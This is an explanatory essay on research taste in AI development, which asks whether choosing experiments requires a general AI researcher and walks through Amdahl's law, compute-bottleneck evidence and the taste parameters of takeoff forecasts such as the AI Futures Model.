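# Does choosing which AI research ideas and experiments to pursue require a general AI researcher?

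## What is research taste, and why would it need a general AI researcher?

Research taste is skill at deciding which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Scientists have long used the phrase, but it has become important in AI research because AI systems now write much of the code for experiments, while people still make most of the decisions about what to run. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI systems that do research, describes this judgment as the step that nobody has yet delegated. Forecasts of AI progress such as the AI Futures Model depend heavily on how soon AI systems acquire taste. Some people go further and hold that good taste requires a general AI researcher, a system that can do the whole job, and that specialised search programs cannot greatly speed up AI research without one.

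### One cycle of AI research

Most AI research is experimental. A team changes something about how it builds a model, trains the model, measures its performance and decides what to change next. One thing the team can change is the pre-training data. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from web pages of uneven quality, so the team has to choose which pages to include.

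*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research taste, includes a small version of this problem as a sample task. The researcher picks 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, ranging from 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese to 12 million of Zulu. A fixed script then trains a small model on the selection. The score is the model's loss on clean text it has not seen, averaged within each language and then across the nine. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%. The researcher has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip.

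Before any of this began, somebody decided that a team should spend its time selecting multilingual data, when it could have worked on the model's architecture, and that Zulu should count as much as Chinese in the score. A company with mostly Chinese customers might weight the languages differently, and no training run could show which weighting is right. These decisions are problem choice, the part of research taste that concerns which questions are worth working on.

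The researcher next designs an experiment. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the first is a deliberately plain baseline, with about 55.5 million tokens from each language, documents taken in pool order, no filtering, and default settings. For Zulu, this means going through the entire pool between four and five times. The researcher needs this baseline to measure the effect of filtering. The researcher also asks for the loss in each language as well as the mean, so that a problem in any one language is visible.

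The next step is implementation, which is coding, running and debugging the experiment the researcher has chosen. In this set-up, a coding agent writes the program that assembles the selection, launches the training script, checks that the model loads and runs the scoring.

The researcher then has to interpret nine losses and their mean. Suppose the Zulu loss is far higher than the others. The model may have memorised the small pool after so many passes, the software that sorted pages by language may have put the wrong pages in the Zulu pile, or 12 million tokens may be too few. Each diagnosis suggests a different next experiment (fewer passes, a filter, or giving up on Zulu and using the tokens elsewhere). A small improvement in the mean might also disappear if the documents came in a different random order. Experimental taste is designing experiments and interpreting their results once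 the problem is set. It includes experiment selection, which is choosing which experiments to use compute on. If one run took two hours, the budget would cover twenty runs, out of an enormous number of possible selections.

Jaffe and Sherburn use rules to separate taste from implementation. The researcher may not write code, the coding agent must send back vague requests instead of filling in the gaps itself, and the agent's reports may not contain interpretation. In ordinary research, the two are less separate. For example, someone debugging a training run may notice an odd curve that leads to the next project.

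Writers also divide the work differently. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts more than sixty research tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Deciding is roughly problem choice, designing and analyzing are mostly experimental taste, and building and running are mostly implementation. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an appendix to a scenario of very fast AI progress, uses only two categories. One of them, "experiment selection", includes having ideas, setting priorities and interpreting results. In *Practicing AI research*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "research taste" only for the choice of topic and treats experiment design and execution together as a separate skill. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition covers both problem choice and experimental taste, though their benchmark measures only experimental taste. So two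 people who disagree about whether AI systems have taste may be talking about different abilities.

### Narrow optimizers, general researchers and agents

A narrow optimizer is a system that searches for high-scoring candidates when someone else has defined both the search space and the score. The data-selection task allows changes to ten training settings, including the learning rate and batch size. A program that tries combinations of these settings and keeps the one with the lowest loss is a narrow optimizer, because someone else supplied the list of settings and the loss.

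A general AI researcher can do the whole job of a human AI researcher, including choosing the problems and the measures of success. The closest match in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is the "superhuman AI researcher", which does the job of the best human researcher thirty times faster and in many copies. A general AI researcher needs the same range of skills but not the speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish the superhuman AI researcher from a "superhuman coder", which implements experiments but need not devise or rank them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws a similar line between a "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and the automated AI researcher that the company is trying to build. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report of an open language model, reserves its top level of autonomy for systems that identify their own research objectives.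 "General" here covers only the job of AI research, so a system could meet the definition without being able to do other jobs, such as running a hospital. Kokotajlo and Lifland have a separate, later milestone for AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions in the light of their results. Agency is easy to confuse with breadth and with skill, because human researchers tend to have some of all of them. AI systems need not:

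- **Skill.** A chess engine plays better than any person and can do nothing else.
- **Breadth.** Early chatbots could answer questions on tax law, Basque grammar and organic chemistry, often no better than a middling student, and they did nothing at all between one question and the next.
- **Agency.** In autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training script, evaluates the result, keeps or discards the change and goes round again; *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) calls this a minimal loop. The agent can act for a long time without help, always on one script and one measure.

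In autoresearch, the language model that makes the edits has broad knowledge, but the loop as a whole fits the definition of a narrow optimizer because a person fixed the script and the measure. "Narrow" therefore describes the task that someone has built around a system, whose own knowledge may be broad.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case for needing a general AI researcher runs as follows.

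1. Once coding is cheap, progress depends on choosing experiments well.
2. Choosing well draws on wide knowledge, and on judgment where no score exists.
3. A narrow optimizer works only inside a given space with a given score.
4. So a general researcher, human or AI, must supply the choice.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, clearly states step 1. Writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, though they still use compute, so the question becomes which experiments are worth running. The reasoning rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Where coding was half the work, even instant coding only doubles the pace. The remaining time goes to waiting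 for experiments and thinking about them, and if compute limits how many experiments a team can run, the team gains most by running better ones.

Step 1 would be false if the number of experiments mattered much more than their quality, so that a lab with mediocre choices and twice the compute reliably beat a lab with excellent choices. It would also be false if most sensible experiments were about equally useful. Anthropic partly supports this view in the same essay, arguing that most progress is incremental and depends mainly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a lab can run, and how fast.

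Step 2 combines two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. One is that choosing ideas and experiments takes wide knowledge. In the data-selection task, it helps to recognise a line of German as a website's navigation menu, to suspect that some of the Zulu pages came from a translation program, and to know how many times a model can train on a text before it stops learning from it. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper about social science, goes much further. It argues that finding new questions and importing ideas from distant fields depend on tacit knowledge, which people cannot write down as rules, and that this judgment is "irreducibly human". That is too strong for the present argument, because it would rule out every AI system, including a general AI researcher. The claim about wide knowledge would be false if a system that had learned only from records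 of past experiments could choose the next one as well as an experienced researcher does.

The other claim in step 2 is that important choices have no score. Kokotajlo and Lifland say it is far harder to check whether a piece of research contributes substantially to its field than whether code passes its tests. Jaffe and Sherburn add that problems at the frontier of AI research rarely have a clean measure of progress, so researchers usually have to build one. The claim would be wrong if a proxy score that takes little compute to measure, such as a small model's loss, tracked an idea's eventual value closely enough for a lab to choose by it.

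Step 3 is true by definition, so any dispute has to be about how much a given space can contain. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on automated robotics research, argues that judgments about research direction cannot come from the measure that a loop is optimizing, and that without outside direction such a loop tends to settle into small refinements of its best result so far. The program that tunes ten training settings will never propose deleting cookie notices from the data, but someone could give it a bigger space to search, such as every program that selects data from the pool, or every program that trains a model, with the finished model's ability as the score. Most of what AI researchers do lies somewhere in that second space. If a search of it found what good researchers find, at an affordable price, step 3 would still be true but would no longer support the conclusion.

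Step 4 follows only if narrow optimizers and general researchers are the only candidates, and they may not be. For example, a language model that ranks proposed experiments has breadth but no agency, and it does not choose the problem. A lab might combine such a model with a predictor of experimental results and a search that needs little compute, and apply them to a problem that a person set years earlier. If this system made good choices, it would refute step 4 but not the other three steps, because no general researcher would be involved in the day-to-day choices.

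None of the four steps is about how well current AI systems choose ideas and experiments. If a model picked experiments better than experts do, that would show that AI can make such choices, but not whether the model had to be general to make them.

### When people can make the choice

Step 4 says "human or AI", so all four steps can be true without any AI system being general. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's main picture of a world with superhuman coders, elite human scientists direct large teams of AI agents that rapidly carry out their research plans. Anthropic similarly argues that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people who spend most of their time setting direction could each steer far more work than before. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. To show that an AI system must be general, the argument needs a further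 premise, that people are too slow or too few to direct the research.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) argues that people would be too slow. A research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so as agents take over more of the work, the steps that people keep become the bottleneck. There could also be too few people to make the decisions. A researcher who needs half an hour to read a result and choose the next experiment can make sixteen decisions in an eight-hour day. Thirty agents that each finish an experiment every hour would need 240, enough to occupy fifteen researchers. A lab can hire that many people with good taste if they are common, but not if there are only a handful.

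Labs that want speed have reason to automate experimental taste, the choice of which experiment to run next, before they automate the choice of problems. In the data-selection task, somebody chose the problem once but might have to choose the next experiment twenty times. Spending a week choosing the problem barely delays a six-month project, but waiting a day for a person to choose each experiment would delay it much more. When choosing experiments, the problem is also already set, and there is often a score for the results. If agents then cut the six months to one week, the week spent choosing the problem would be half of the total time. A lab unwilling to accept that delay would need an AI system that could choose problems too.

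## Is the choice of experiments really the scarce input in AI research?

The first step of the argument depends on how much experiment compute (the computing power available for research runs) limits research once coding takes little effort, and on how far choosing better experiments can make up for a shortage of compute.

### Faster coding on its own

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on coding and 40 on waiting for runs, reading results and deciding what to do next. If coding becomes 100 times faster, the whole project takes 40.6 hours, so by Amdahl's law research goes about 2.5 times faster. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speedup in coding, which already makes the project 2.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would make it only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40 hours would remain.

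The next improvement depends on how the other 40 hours are spent. If 30 go on waiting for runs and 10 on thinking, instant thinking would cut the total to 30.6 hours. Better thinking could save more by reducing the number of runs. A researcher who reached the same result with half as many experiments would halve all the remaining work and finish in about 20 hours. Better taste in experiments can therefore save much more time than people spend exercising it.

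Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work after one part of it becomes much faster. But when code takes almost no time to write, a lab can write much more of it to save something that is still scarce.

### From 100 times faster coding to five times faster progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on this in their forecast for a superhuman coder. They suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster and estimate that algorithmic progress, which is getting more capability from the same computing power, becomes about 5 times faster. That is double the figure in the example above. The extra speed comes from using cheap labor to get more out of each chip:

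| What cheap coding changes | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| The lab can give its most valuable project all the compute for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams look for smaller experiments that answer the same question | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Agents catch bugs before a run and stop hopeless runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
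| Identical copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first row needs some explanation. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a team with a fifth of a lab's compute today would go about 1.5 times faster if it had all of it. The chips would sit idle while the team wrote code, so the speedup would not justify taking compute from the other teams. If the code for the next experiment were ready almost as soon as the last one finished, the team could go nearly five times faster.

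Together, the five rows give a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90% range from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland round this down to 5 and call it a guess. The speed-ups in the first two rows also depend on taste. Concentrating compute on one project helps only if someone knows which project to choose, and a small experiment helps only if someone can tell whether its result will carry over to a larger model, so a lab with a superhuman coder and poor judgment should expect less than a fivefold speed-up.

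This method may also overestimate speed-ups. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied it to a superhuman AI researcher, they got a speed-up of 417, but they rejected this in favour of 25, a figure they took mainly from surveys. In one of these surveys, from March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated the effect of having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. On average, they expected overall progress to be about 5 times faster, but their estimates of the separate effects multiplied to about 14.

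Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, when AI does all the research and experiment compute stays constant. The median is not much more than the 5 times that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from automating coding alone, even though it includes automating the choice of experiments. The two forecasts come from different people using different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure what taste adds, but it does show how far forecasters disagree about it.

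### A formula for experiment throughput

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since replaced this list with a formula. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), experiment throughput is the amount of experimenting that a project gets done per unit of time. It depends on compute and coding labor:

*X* = [*α* (*C*^0.65)^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = −0.155

Here *X* is throughput, *C* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labor, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes compute more important. Raising *C* to the power 0.65 means ten times the compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much. *L* is already discounted for parallel work, so 100 times as many coders count as roughly 10 times the labor.

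Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, and *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. If *ρ* were 1, extra labor could replace compute completely. If it were a very large negative number, the scarcer input would determine the output. The central estimate of −0.155 is only slightly below zero, but any negative value limits how far extra labor can raise throughput. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero, and throughput approaches *α*^(1/*ρ*) × *C*^0.65.

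With compute at today's level and an illustrative *α* of 0.7, the ceiling is 0.7^(−6.45), or about 10. With an *α* of 0.9, it is about 2, so a modest disagreement over one weight changes the ceiling fivefold. The modelers' 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labor is even wider, running from 2 to 201. At the bottom of this range, a lab with unlimited coding labor would soon have little left to improve except its compute and its choice of experiments. At the top, additional coding labor would keep speeding up research for a very long time.

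On this formula, adding coders also brings strongly diminishing returns long before throughput reaches its ceiling. With an *α* of 0.7, 100 times as many coders would multiply throughput by only 1.8, and a million times as many would multiply it by about 4.

In the model, taste is a separate number that multiplies throughput. Once coding labor is unlimited, doubling the value of the average experiment has the same effect as 2.9 times the compute. The AI Futures Project therefore expects further progress in coding to matter less and less, and the fastest scenarios to come from better taste.

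A lab that is short of compute for experiments could take some from its other activities, a possibility the model excludes by holding the shares fixed. There may be little left to take within the research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. Moving that 10% to experiments would raise throughput by at most 7% on the formula above, and would leave the company with no new model to sell. The lab could also take compute from serving customers, but that compute earns the money that pays for research.

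Labs can also buy more compute. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. With unlimited coding labor, tripling experiment compute would double throughput. That is a large gain, but labs would still have to choose among experiments, because abundant coding labor also increases the number they could run.

### What companies' spending shows

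Only some of the values in the AI Futures Model rest on data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how well labor can replace compute from companies' behaviour. It uses wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 data points, each for one company in one year.

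They were estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, extra research labor can keep speeding up progress even if compute stays fixed, whereas below 1 the fixed compute eventually limits progress. The exponent in the AI Futures Model corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87, though the labor in that model is only coding.

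Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58 when they measured compute as operations on a chip, which makes the two good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they measured compute as the number of experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Economic theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

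The difference comes from how each version prices compute. In both, wages fell as a share of companies' research spending. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many more that compute's share of spending rose, as one would expect if compute can replace labor. But the biggest models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as the price rose, they probably could not do without them.

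So the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. For the same reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed.

The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious problem because the study is meant to measure how that number responds to prices. They acknowledge that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year that implies experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training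 differently. Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 (substitutes) to 0.89 (complements) when they calculated compute prices another way.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Neither method would measure taste separately unless it also distinguished better researchers from worse ones, which Whitfill and Wu's model does not do.

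Informal polls suggest that compute is important but far from the only limit on research speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. If compute were the only limit, the answer would be 10%. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess 40% for researchers at leading labs, whose work uses more compute.

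### Whether good ideas need large experiments

Past improvements in training language models give more direct evidence on how large experiments have to be. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible by changing the components of a small model one at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient.

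Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The biggest was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, which today's language models use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach modest performance and 29 times less to reach better performance. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to this change and a better balance between model size and training data. That figure relies on extrapolating far beyond their own models, which had fewer than 30 million parameters.

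A lab that tested the transformer only on tiny models would have underestimated it, which supports the view that experiments need a lot of compute. A few changes produced most of the gains, even in a sample of innovations that had already succeeded. This counts against the idea that most sensible experiments are about equally useful. If true, that idea would undermine the first step of the argument.

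But researchers have often found good ideas with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute the original papers' experiments used for 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A quarter needed almost none, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on one machine with eight chips. An idea that becomes much more valuable at scale may still look good enough in a small experiment for someone to pursue it.

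Barnett also found that the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Cunningham and colleagues cite a factor of 4 to 5 a year for training runs. The compute used per experiment therefore seems to have grown more slowly than the compute used to train the models the experiments were meant to improve, which makes a complete compute bottleneck less likely.

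These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the real totals were higher. The failures matter most for estimating how much compute better research taste could save. If a lab runs twenty failed experiments for every success, better judgment could save most of its experiment compute, but if half of its experiments succeed, it could save much less. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute is spent on unsuccessful work.

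Labs might also move towards research that needs less compute, as Lifland expects them to once labor is abundant. The AI Futures Model leaves this out, so his own forecast is slightly faster than the model's. Relying more on small experiments would ease the shortage of compute, but someone would still have to decide which results justified a large-scale test.

### Whether implementation is still scarce

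Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that this makes a researcher about √8, or 2.8, times as productive, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and if coding and their other work can partly replace each other. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree. If coding couldn't replace any of their other work, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code. However, some of the extra code may be wordier than before, or barely useful.

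A more productive researcher still has to share the lab's compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold increase in labor makes research overall about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two, with the acceleration "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Yet in an internal survey the previous month, the median respondent claimed to be getting four times as much done.

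Some of this gap is probably overconfidence. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The rest is what one would expect if compute and judgment were now holding research back. This supports a weaker version of the first step, in which taste is one of two scarce inputs and a lab can buy more of the other, compute.

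Implementation is not fully solved either. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. A hidden bug can make a good idea look bad, so a lab may choose the right experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion.

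## How do takeoff models put a number on research taste?

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI progress goes once AI systems do much of AI research. Including research taste in one requires estimating how much good judgment adds to progress and how quickly AI systems acquire it. Taste is usually expressed as a taste multiplier, the ratio of a researcher's progress to the median researcher's at the same experiment throughput. A researcher with a taste multiplier of 3 makes as much progress with ten experiments as the median researcher makes with thirty.

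### The estimates in AI 2027

In their April 2025 forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland based their figure for research taste on the answers of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked these friends how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times; Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. For taste alone, excluding engineering, the median answer was 3.25 times. These are informed guesses, since nobody has observed a company where every researcher is as good as the best one.

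The forecast estimates a speed-up of 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, but it treats taste differently in each estimate. The 5 is a guess that excludes any gain from help with choosing experiments, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to have about as much taste as a researcher at the company's 25th percentile.

They reached the 25 in two main ways. One was to start with today's staff and add the advantages of AI researchers one at a time:

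| Change | Effect on the speed of progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster with the same total compute | 7 times | Extrapolation from informal polls about working with less compute |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 times | Brainstorming about what they could do |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times | The survey of eight people, adjusted by judgment |
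| Copies of one AI share its blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 times | A guess |

Together these give 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. The other estimate started from the March 2024 survey in which AI company employees expected a fivefold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of current progress comes from larger training runs, and their own figure covers only algorithms. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 and got 24, with a range of 5 to 112.

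They were surprised that the two results were so close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the 2.5. That number comes from a judgment that a company with its present mix of staff already has half of the 6.25-fold advantage on a logarithmic scale (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25).

Taste is only part of the factor of 2.5, which also covers engineering. Halving the taste gap of 3.25 in the same way gives 1.8, so better individual taste contributes less than a factor of two to the 25-fold speed-up. Some of the gain from extra workers is also taste in a broad sense, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect them to put more thought into designing each experiment and choosing the next. But most of the speed-up comes from having many more researchers who work much faster.

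Taste matters far more in the later stages of the forecast. The next milestone is an AI that exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that engineering would no longer hold such a system back, so they multiply the 25 by 3.25 twice, or roughly 10, to get 250. They think taste could eventually improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans, though they call this highly speculative. They argue that human taste varies widely with no sign of a ceiling, and that the unseen part of a range is probably about as long as the part people have seen.

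### The steps of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaces this chain of multipliers with equations. It has 33 parameters, about six of which concern taste. The values below come from the December 2025 version.

The modelers begin with human researchers, assuming that taste within a company follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste multiplier of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, a figure they took from a small survey. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53. A researcher better than 84% of colleagues therefore has a multiplier of about 1.53, and one better than 98% has about 2.3.

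The modelers then place AI systems on the same scale as human researchers, based on each system's effective compute. This is the training compute that today's methods would need to produce an equally capable model, so it grows when a lab uses more chips or finds better algorithms. Each time effective compute doubles, AI taste improves by a fixed percentage, about 19% at the modelers' median values. A tenfold increase would multiply taste by about 1.8, a gain of 1.35 standard deviations. An AI with the taste of a median researcher would need about 200 times as much effective compute to match a researcher at the 99.9th percentile.

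The model applies the same rule beyond the human range. Kwa, who wrote a long summary of the model, was unsure whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times better, as the formula implies. The modelers answered that the full model has a ceiling on taste, which slows its growth well above the human range. In their survey, taste also rose about as steeply near the top of the human range as in the middle. This supports the formula for people, but it is weak evidence about minds far beyond them.

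The company's research taste is the average taste of its researchers, after AI systems have replaced every human whose taste is worse than the AI's. Multiplying this average by experiment throughput gives research effort. More research effort improves software efficiency, which is how much capability the company gets from each unit of training compute. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, and the AI's taste improves as effective compute grows.

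### Whose taste counts

The averaging rule has a large effect on how much a lab gains from AI taste. Without AI, the average is about 1.09, slightly above the median of 1 because a few researchers are far above it. (For a lognormal distribution, this average is exp(*σ*²/2), where *σ* is the natural logarithm of 1.53, or about 0.42.) If an AI takes over the experiments of everyone it beats, and throughput stays the same, the rule gives these results:

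| Share of researchers the AI beats | AI's taste multiplier | Company average | Research effort compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.65 | 1.11 | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.1 times |
| 84% | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.5 times |
| 98% | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.1 times |
| 99.9% | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.4 times |

An AI as good as the median researcher makes little difference, because it replaces only people who were contributing less than average. Most of the gains come as AI passes the better researchers. Once everyone has top-level taste, the company progresses about 3.4 times as fast with the same experiments.

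If the best researcher already sets the direction for everyone, the company's taste is 3.7 before any AI arrives, and replacing the entire staff with AI at 3.7 gains almost nothing. If the best tenth of researchers chose all the experiments, the average would start at about 2.1 and the gain would be 1.7 times. So with the same human researchers and the same AI, the gain could range from almost nothing to 3.4 times, depending on who chooses the experiments.

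Kwa raised this problem, saying that the top 0.3% of researchers probably contribute much more than 0.3% of a lab's total taste, since they can set research directions. The modelers agreed that something other than an average might be better, and said they had meant to change it but ran out of time. They thought a more realistic version would be complicated because it would need to track how much compute each person or AI controls. They also acknowledged that they don't model how human and AI taste might complement each other.

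In their earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that a company's present staff already had half of the advantage of an all-star staff. With a 3.7-fold gap in taste, that leaves a gain of only 1.9 times, compared with 3.4 times under the averaging rule. Averaging implies that a company with a normal mix of talent is barely better than one made up entirely of median researchers.

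The average is probably more realistic for small decisions than for large ones. A few people may choose a lab's main projects, while hundreds of others decide which run to launch next. A single average can't represent an AI whose excellent experimental taste improves those hundreds of people's daily choices but not the choice of projects.

### The taste-only singularity

The averaging rule stops mattering once AI systems have replaced every researcher, because the company's taste is then the AI's taste. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how quickly better taste leads to better AI. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* explains the idea without equations. Suppose an automated researcher as good as the top human experts doubles its own taste by doing AI research, then doubles it again. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, and the pattern continues, taste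 improves faster and faster.

In the AI Futures Model, a taste-only singularity is this kind of acceleration in capability through better taste alone, with no extra compute or coding labor. Whether it happens depends on a race between improving taste and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The modelers represent the difficulty with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *R*

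Here *S* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort, and *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, *R* × *S*^(−*β*). At the median *β* of 0.315, doubling efficiency lowers that rate by about 20% for the same research effort.

With training compute fixed, effective compute is proportional to *S*, so AI taste is proportional to *S*^*m*, where *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Since taste multiplies research effort, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*), which rises if *m* is greater than *β* and falls if *m* is smaller. The median value of *m* is 0.248, so in the median case improvements in taste alone don't produce a singularity.

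For example, taste doubles when software efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^(1/0.248), or about 16. By then, ideas are so much harder to find that, without the improvement in taste, the same research effort would increase efficiency only 41% as fast. The doubling of taste raises this to 83%, so taste takes about 1.2 times as long to double again. In general, each doubling of taste takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before.

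Small changes in the assumptions would reverse this result. The doublings would get faster if each doubling of effective compute improved taste by 25%, instead of the median assumption of 19%. A wider gap between human researchers would have the same effect, because the modelers measure AI progress in human standard deviations. With the other median values unchanged, the gap would be wide enough if the researcher at the 99.9th percentile had 5.3 times the median researcher's taste, instead of the 3.7 times assumed in the model. Whether the model predicts runaway progress in AI can therefore depend on a survey answer about human colleagues.

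Lifland's simulations vary all these parameters. In 38% of them, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling faster than the last. In 17%, the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The modelers attribute most of the change between the two forecasts to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn also note that takeoff speed after full coding automation is highly sensitive to this rate.

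Progress can still be fast without a singularity driven by research taste alone, since compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving. In the median simulation with Lifland's parameters, AI takes about five years to go from being able to replace a company's coders to being far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. His own estimate is two years, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

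One reader of the model objected to its treatment of taste as simply rising with capability. He sees taste as a set of rules of thumb about which experiments are worth running. Researchers learn these rules by running experiments or reading about other people's, and the rules become less reliable as research moves into new areas. If so, an AI's taste would depend on how many experiments it could learn from and how much it learned from each. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* that a researcher with enough taste could infer everything from past results and stop experimenting. A shortage of compute would then slow both the experiments and the improvement in taste that was supposed to compensate for slower experiments.

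### A feedback loop without taste

Cunningham and colleagues study the same feedback loop without a separate number for taste. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI alone can keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in human labor or training compute. It happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
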